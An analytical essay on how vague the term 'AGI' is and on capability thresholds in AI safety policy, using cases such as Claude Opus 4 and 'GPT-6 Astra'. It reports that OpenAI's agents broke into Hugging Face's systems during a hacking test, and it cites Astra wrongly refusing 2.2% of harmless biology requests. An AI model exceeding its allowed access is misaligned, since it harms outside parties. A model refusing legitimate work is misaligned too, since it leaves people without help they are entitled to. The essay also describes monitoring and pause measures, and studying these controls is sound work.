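In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and propose a score to measure it. Using a model of human intelligence from psychological testing, they divide cognition into ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and vision, each worth 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

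Hendrycks and colleagues' 57% score for GPT-5 measures how much of the ability the system has, whereas a degree of truth, in degree theory, measures how well the word fits. The score therefore doesn't imply that "GPT-5 is AGI" is 57% true, and they don't propose this. A man 1.5 metres tall has more than 80% of the height of a man 1.8 metres tall, but "he is tall" is not 80% true of him. On their definition, only a score of 100% is a full match, so "GPT-5 is AGI" is simply false. Someone with a looser definition might count scores of 90% or more as clear cases and scores below 60% as clear non-cases, but GPT-5 would still be a clear non-case.

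Weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice, and the total doesn't show the unevenness that makes people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. A system with perfect marks for nine abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, but it might be useless as an employee because it would have to relearn the job every day. A system that scored 90% on all ten abilities would have the same total and might be far more useful.

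### What people disagree about

Much of the September dispute was about different meanings of the same word. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts prominent definitions into five families by what they measure, plus a position that gives no yes-or-no answer. He then tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that AI was replacing workers. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so others might reach different results, but his main point that the same evidence can produce opposite verdicts still holds.

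The table compares Astra in a similar way. OpenAI itself has used two of these definitions, and Toner quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the last one.

| What AGI requires | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Doing things beyond its direct training (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, as did much earlier models |
| Being generally smarter than humans (OpenAI) | Brockman thinks so |
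| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Narayanan and Kapoor think no laboratory test could show this |
| Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | ARC Prize sees too little evidence |
| All the cognitive capabilities humans have (Hassabis) | Walsh would be "amazed" |

Agüera y Arcas and Walsh could agree about everything Astra can do and still give different answers, so their disagreement comes mostly from the ambiguity of "AGI". Goertzel and Brockman seem to have more similar standards in mind but give different weight to what Astra lacks, a problem that arises because its capabilities are jagged. Vagueness becomes the main difficulty only once people have fixed a meaning and the weights and try to say which model was the first AGI.

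Even a precise-looking definition leaves much unspecified. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, responded to OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" by asking which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. Majumdar (2026) formalizes such questions in *The Relativity of AGI*, where a claim of AGI is undefined until it specifies a family of tasks, how often each kind comes up, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. Astra's two ARC scores show why the resource budget matters, since the games were the same and only the memory arrangements differed.

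Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. Suppose the standard is success on 90% of tasks and a system succeeds on exactly 90%. If the tasks it fails become even slightly more common, it no longer meets the standard. Like any exact cut-off, this standard avoids the sorites paradox because it does not tolerate small changes.

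People could agree to call a system "AGI" only when it qualifies on every reasonable definition. This is roughly the supervaluationist's standard for truth, though none of the participants puts it that way. It works well for clear cases. A spam filter fails every definition, so anyone can say that it isn't AGI. For Astra, the claim "this is AGI" would be neither true nor false, which matches Toner's description of systems inside the cloud.

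The rule that AGI has arrived only when every reasonable definition is met depends on which definitions are reasonable. Toner's list includes one, from Cassio Pennachin and Goertzel, that requires a program to have its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". If that definition counts, nobody may ever be able to confirm that AGI exists, but excluding it would shift the dispute to what "reasonable" means. The rule would also give poor warning of AGI, because it would include definitions based on economic impact, which Narayanan and Kapoor think can be applied only in retrospect.

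### Looking for a natural break

Vagueness would matter less if AI passed quickly from clearly not AGI to clearly AGI. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 looks like such a jump, but Astra was only four points above GPT-5.6 Sol on Epoch's general index. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July, according to ARC Prize's results page. ARC Prize called Astra a step change, but other models have scored between GPT-5.6 and Astra on the test, including Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%.

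A better candidate would be a point at which AI starts to affect the world differently. Toner suggests several, including AI that fully automates AI research and AI that no longer needs humans to survive. If automated research set off very rapid improvement, systems might pass through all the borderline cases in months. Ord considers such rapid improvement credible but unlikely. Without it, full automation may just be the end of a long series in which people do a little less each year.

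Ajeya Cotra develops the survival milestone in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human died. It would have to use robots to run power stations, repair buildings, mine quartz and make chips. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that AI was more likely than not to reach this milestone within ten years. She prefers the milestone to AGI because it is more concrete and is obviously connected to catastrophe, since AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

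Cotra expects an ambiguous period even for this milestone, when AI systems do nearly everything and nobody is sure whether they could replace the few remaining humans. Most of that uncertainty would be ignorance rather than vagueness. People could investigate whether the power stations would keep running by testing which human jobs the machines can take over. In that respect, her milestone improves on "AGI", because people can know everything about a model's abilities and still be unsure whether the term applies. But the milestone would come too late to serve as an alarm, and Cotra warns against waiting for it before putting safety measures in place.

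### When a contract depends on the word

For years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because of its agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor. Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached it. The board could in effect end some of Microsoft's rights by declaring that a vague word applied.

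Aguilera Briones argues that people assessing a definition should also ask who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it and who profits from the verdict. The original clause did badly on those questions, whatever the merits of OpenAI's definition. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to cover models built after AGI, so the panel's decision mattered less.

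The panel addressed the conflict of interest but not the vagueness of "AGI". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would probably have verified AGI at once, while Bach and Marcus would probably have refused, so whoever chose the members might have effectively decided the result.

The companies later removed the trigger. When reporters asked in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler complains that this made the announcement free marketing. Removing the trigger also let Brockman call AGI fuzzy and say that it had arrived without causing a lawsuit. A fixed expiry date would have been as arbitrary as any line the panel might have drawn, but both companies could easily have told when it had passed.

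## Drawing lines for safety policy and law

OpenAI and Microsoft could do without the word "AGI" because their contract only had to settle when certain rights ended. A safety rule has to depend on what an AI model can do, and the danger from its skill at hacking or biology grows without any obvious starting point. Yet most decisions based on that danger are all-or-nothing, such as whether a company releases a model or a regulator opens a case.

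Speed limits deal with the same problem. A car at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50. But drivers know in advance what a limit of 50 requires, a camera can check it, and a driver caught at 60 can't argue that "fast" has borderline cases. The limit still gets some cases wrong, because it forbids harmless speeding on an empty road and permits driving at 50 in thick fog. A duty to drive with reasonable care covers the fog, but drivers, police and judges may disagree about what is reasonable.

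In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a precise rule costs more to write, while a standard such as "reasonable care" costs more each time someone applies it. Precise rules therefore make more sense when the same situation comes up often. Companies release only a few of the most advanced models each year, and a mistake about one could do great harm, so Kaplow's argument favours examining each model individually. At present, though, the companies do most of the examining themselves and earn more if the verdict is lenient, which is a good reason to want at least some lines that they can't get around by argument.

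### Counting operations

Some AI laws draw the line at an amount of training compute. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

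A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the European threshold of 10^25. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The law treats the two models differently, though few people would say that the extra two trillion tokens make a safe model dangerous.

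These thresholds are weak because computation is only a proxy for danger. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less training, developers can train a small model on a large one's answers, and a model can perform better by reasoning for longer after training. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of capable models. It also still covers models that are no longer remarkable. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above the European threshold.

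European law allows exceptions on both sides of its threshold. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such risk. These exceptions correct some mistakes, but they also bring back the arguments that a numerical threshold was supposed to prevent.

The number works better as a filter for deciding which developers must set their own, vaguer thresholds. California requires large developers above its numerical line to publish their own safety framework, including the capability thresholds they use. OpenAI (2026) kept its existing Preparedness Framework as the foundation when it published a document in May explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules.

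### Naming the danger

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also describe dangerous abilities in words.

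| Threshold | What a model must be able to do | Where borderline cases arise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | How good a "reasonable" defence is |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | How many is "many", and what counts as "hardened" or "novel" |
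| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | How much of a speed-up is due to automation |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much help is enough |

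Some of this wording is quite exact. Anthropic defines "competitive cost" as within a factor of five. If AI normally improves ninefold in a year, measured in effective computation, Anthropic takes doubling the pace to mean two years' improvement in one, or 81-fold. But the threshold is still vague, because automation must also plausibly account for a "substantial" part of the increase.

A vague threshold may also be in the wrong place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High cybersecurity threshold "pretty vague" and also objects that it requires automation. An AI that made human hackers far more productive could be dangerous before it automated anything.

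To apply its thresholds, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are exact scores on particular tests. A model that reaches one may have crossed the real threshold, but an internal Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation using "holistic judgment". The choice of scores is also partly a judgement. For one biology test, in which a model predicts how changes to a protein affect its function, OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes setting it as "difficult".

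### Claude Opus 4 and the zone of ambiguity

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. It would pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Claude Opus 4 became the first hard case in May 2025, when Anthropic had to judge whether it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In one trial, people using Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon did about two and a half times as well as people with only the internet. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this level of capability for every earlier model but could no longer do so for Opus 4. It therefore applied the third level of safeguards without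 concluding that the model had crossed the threshold.

This was a sensible way to handle a borderline case, because Anthropic could act without settling what "significantly" meant. It worked partly because the safeguards placed what Anthropic (2026) considered a reasonable burden on its operations, though the company doubted that this would hold at higher levels.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy, partly because the thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models were also available by the time such trials ended. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Most of this ambiguity is uncertainty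 rather than vagueness, since a faster and better trial would reduce it, but even a perfect trial wouldn't settle how much help counts as "significant".

The new policy keeps capability thresholds, but the strictest measures attached to them are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The policy calls for a strong argument from developers that a model is safe, instead of a fixed level of safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what a good argument is. Its other reasons for the change include a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest requirements without help from governments and competitors. The new policy reflects more accurately how little the tests can prove, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

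### GPT-6 Astra and the word "many"

OpenAI also acted before it was sure. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

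A model is Critical if it can, "without human intervention", find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's most direct evidence came from giving Astra the source code of a browser and of an operating system's kernel (its core) and telling it to break in. Experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas.

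Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the public version's defences and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra's successful attacks affected browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

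Whether this meets the test depends on how one interprets its wording. Two systems in OpenAI's own trials, plus several in Irregular's, may or may not count as "many". If "hardened" means "fully hardened", Irregular's results count against the Critical label. Someone strict about "without human intervention" could object that a person had to tell Astra that its first browser attack wasn't good enough. OpenAI doesn't explain how it settled these questions and says only that, based on its evaluations, it believes Astra meets the threshold. Astra looks like a borderline case that OpenAI classified as Critical out of caution.

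The Critical label delayed Astra's release only briefly. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its protections, judged them sufficient and released the model on 3 September. The company decided both whether Astra met the vague threshold for Critical and whether its safeguards met the equally vague requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

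OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, which in 2025 it had expected to update before any model became Critical. The rewrite was still under way on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have been Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The headline refers to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was rewriting the framework more because models were nearing the thresholds than because the thresholds were hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses High and Critical.

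### One more small step

If a company compares each model only with the last, no release ever looks like the one to stop. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar problem in *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that gives him constant electric current, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each increase seems worth taking. At the top setting, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to zero.

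The forced march is about when a speaker should change her description, while Quinn's puzzle is about when someone should stop. The man in the puzzle prefers each setting to the one before but prefers the first to the last, so his preferences are circular. Quinn thought he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. But when he reaches that point, one more step still looks better, and he may wonder why his earlier plan should bind him.

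Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy replied in 1997 that if the top setting hurts far more than zero, some steps must increase the pain the man can expect, even if he can't notice the increase in a single comparison. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012) argue instead that living without serious pain is a vague goal, which no single step defeats but a thousand steps do. The man may therefore take some steps but must stop in time, although no particular stopping point is uniquely right.

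Arntzenius and McCarthy's reply fits AI well when the danger is probabilistic. Suppose each release adds a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly risk of a disaster. No test could detect any one increase, but fifty releases would add five percentage points. Tenenbaum and Raffman explain better why a company can't defend its exact stopping point but should still have one.

The comparison is limited because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, whereas Quinn's man can't turn his device down. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers misuse of such models less worrying because people would probably notice small-scale harm before large-scale harm, and the company could then withdraw the model. This is a fair argument for relying less on lines drawn in advance, but it doesn't apply to a disaster without smaller ones before it, or to a model whose weights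 anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Baselines, advance lines and margins

One remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed starting point, so that small improvements add up. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and its threshold for AI research uses its researchers' productivity in 2024 as the baseline. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023.

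The drawback is that a fixed baseline still flags new models as dangerous after the danger has spread. If several rival models already give the same help, holding back another may protect nobody, even if it far exceeds the 2021 baseline. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The company must say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival and not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk. These are real restrictions, but the last one could still permit a long series of small increases, none of them meaningful on its own.

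Limits set relative to human capability have a similar problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes it as proposing "evolving limits" and proof of sufficient safeguards at successive capability thresholds, and dismisses this as a fancy way of having no limits. That is too harsh on the thresholds, which could be strict. But if people become more capable by using AI, a limit set relative to them may rise along with the capability of the AI it is supposed to restrain.

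Quinn's own remedy is to agree on a line in advance. This prevents a company from choosing the line after seeing which side its new model falls on, but it risks false alarms when the test is poor. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memory inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that. OpenAI built a newer test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra did well on that too. If Astra had done badly on the newer test, a strict line on the first would have flagged the model for its memory rather than its ability to develop new attacks. Fixing a bad line requires letting someone move it, and usually only the company that wants to release the model can do so.

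A safety margin sets the threshold for action below the point where the danger seems serious. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* says that a line far from danger is less ambiguous, and complains that companies' policies have them try to stop just before the danger and "not a second earlier".

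A line set below the point of danger lets a test catch more dangerous models, but the test also flags more safe ones. Suppose serious danger starts at a score of 80 and the test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. With the line at 80, the test misses a model whose true score is 80 half the time. With the line at 75, it misses that model about 5% of the time, but it also flags 16% of the time when a model's true score is 72, and half the time when it is 75. If scores rose by 14 points a year, as on Epoch AI's index, the five-point margin would also trigger the safeguards about four months early.

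OpenAI's figures give some idea of the practical burden of caution. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in one kind of training, prompted partly by the Hugging Face incident, and monitoring that takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to stop the work. The burden also falls on users. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the rate of unsafe answers to the most dangerous requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. That looks like a good trade overall, but less so for biologists whose legitimate work the model refuses to help with.

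### Do dangerous abilities jump?

Drawing a line would be easier if dangerous abilities arrived suddenly, because the line could go between the levels before and after the jump. Sol and Astra scored close together on Epoch's general index, but OpenAI reports that particular abilities changed very unevenly.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
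| Long, multi-stage attacks, average success (Irregular) | 27% | 59% |
| Breaking through software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out what a program does without its source code, in four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Predicting protein function (alarm at 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting whether coronaviruses enter cells (alarm at 0.75) | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Hacking ability rose steeply in one release, while biological prediction improved modestly or hardly at all. A single general threshold, whether set in computation or on an index, would therefore fit at most one of these dangers well. The hacking results don't show a clean gap in which to place a threshold either. Irregular's challenges vary in difficulty, and Astra solved more of them but not the hardest. Versions from partway through Astra's training might also fill much of the gap between the two released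 models.

Researchers had an earlier version of this argument about "emergent abilities", which seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford showed that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. The program-analysis test in the table likewise requires a model to meet all six objectives to solve a challenge. If the objectives were independent, raising the chance of meeting each from 90% to 99% would raise the rate of complete solutions from 53% to 94%.

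For safety, however, all-or-nothing scoring may be right. An attack that fails at its last step doesn't get in, so steady progress on every step can still produce a fairly sudden rise in successful break-ins. A company that tracks the steps separately has a better chance of foreseeing that rise and drawing its line before it happens.
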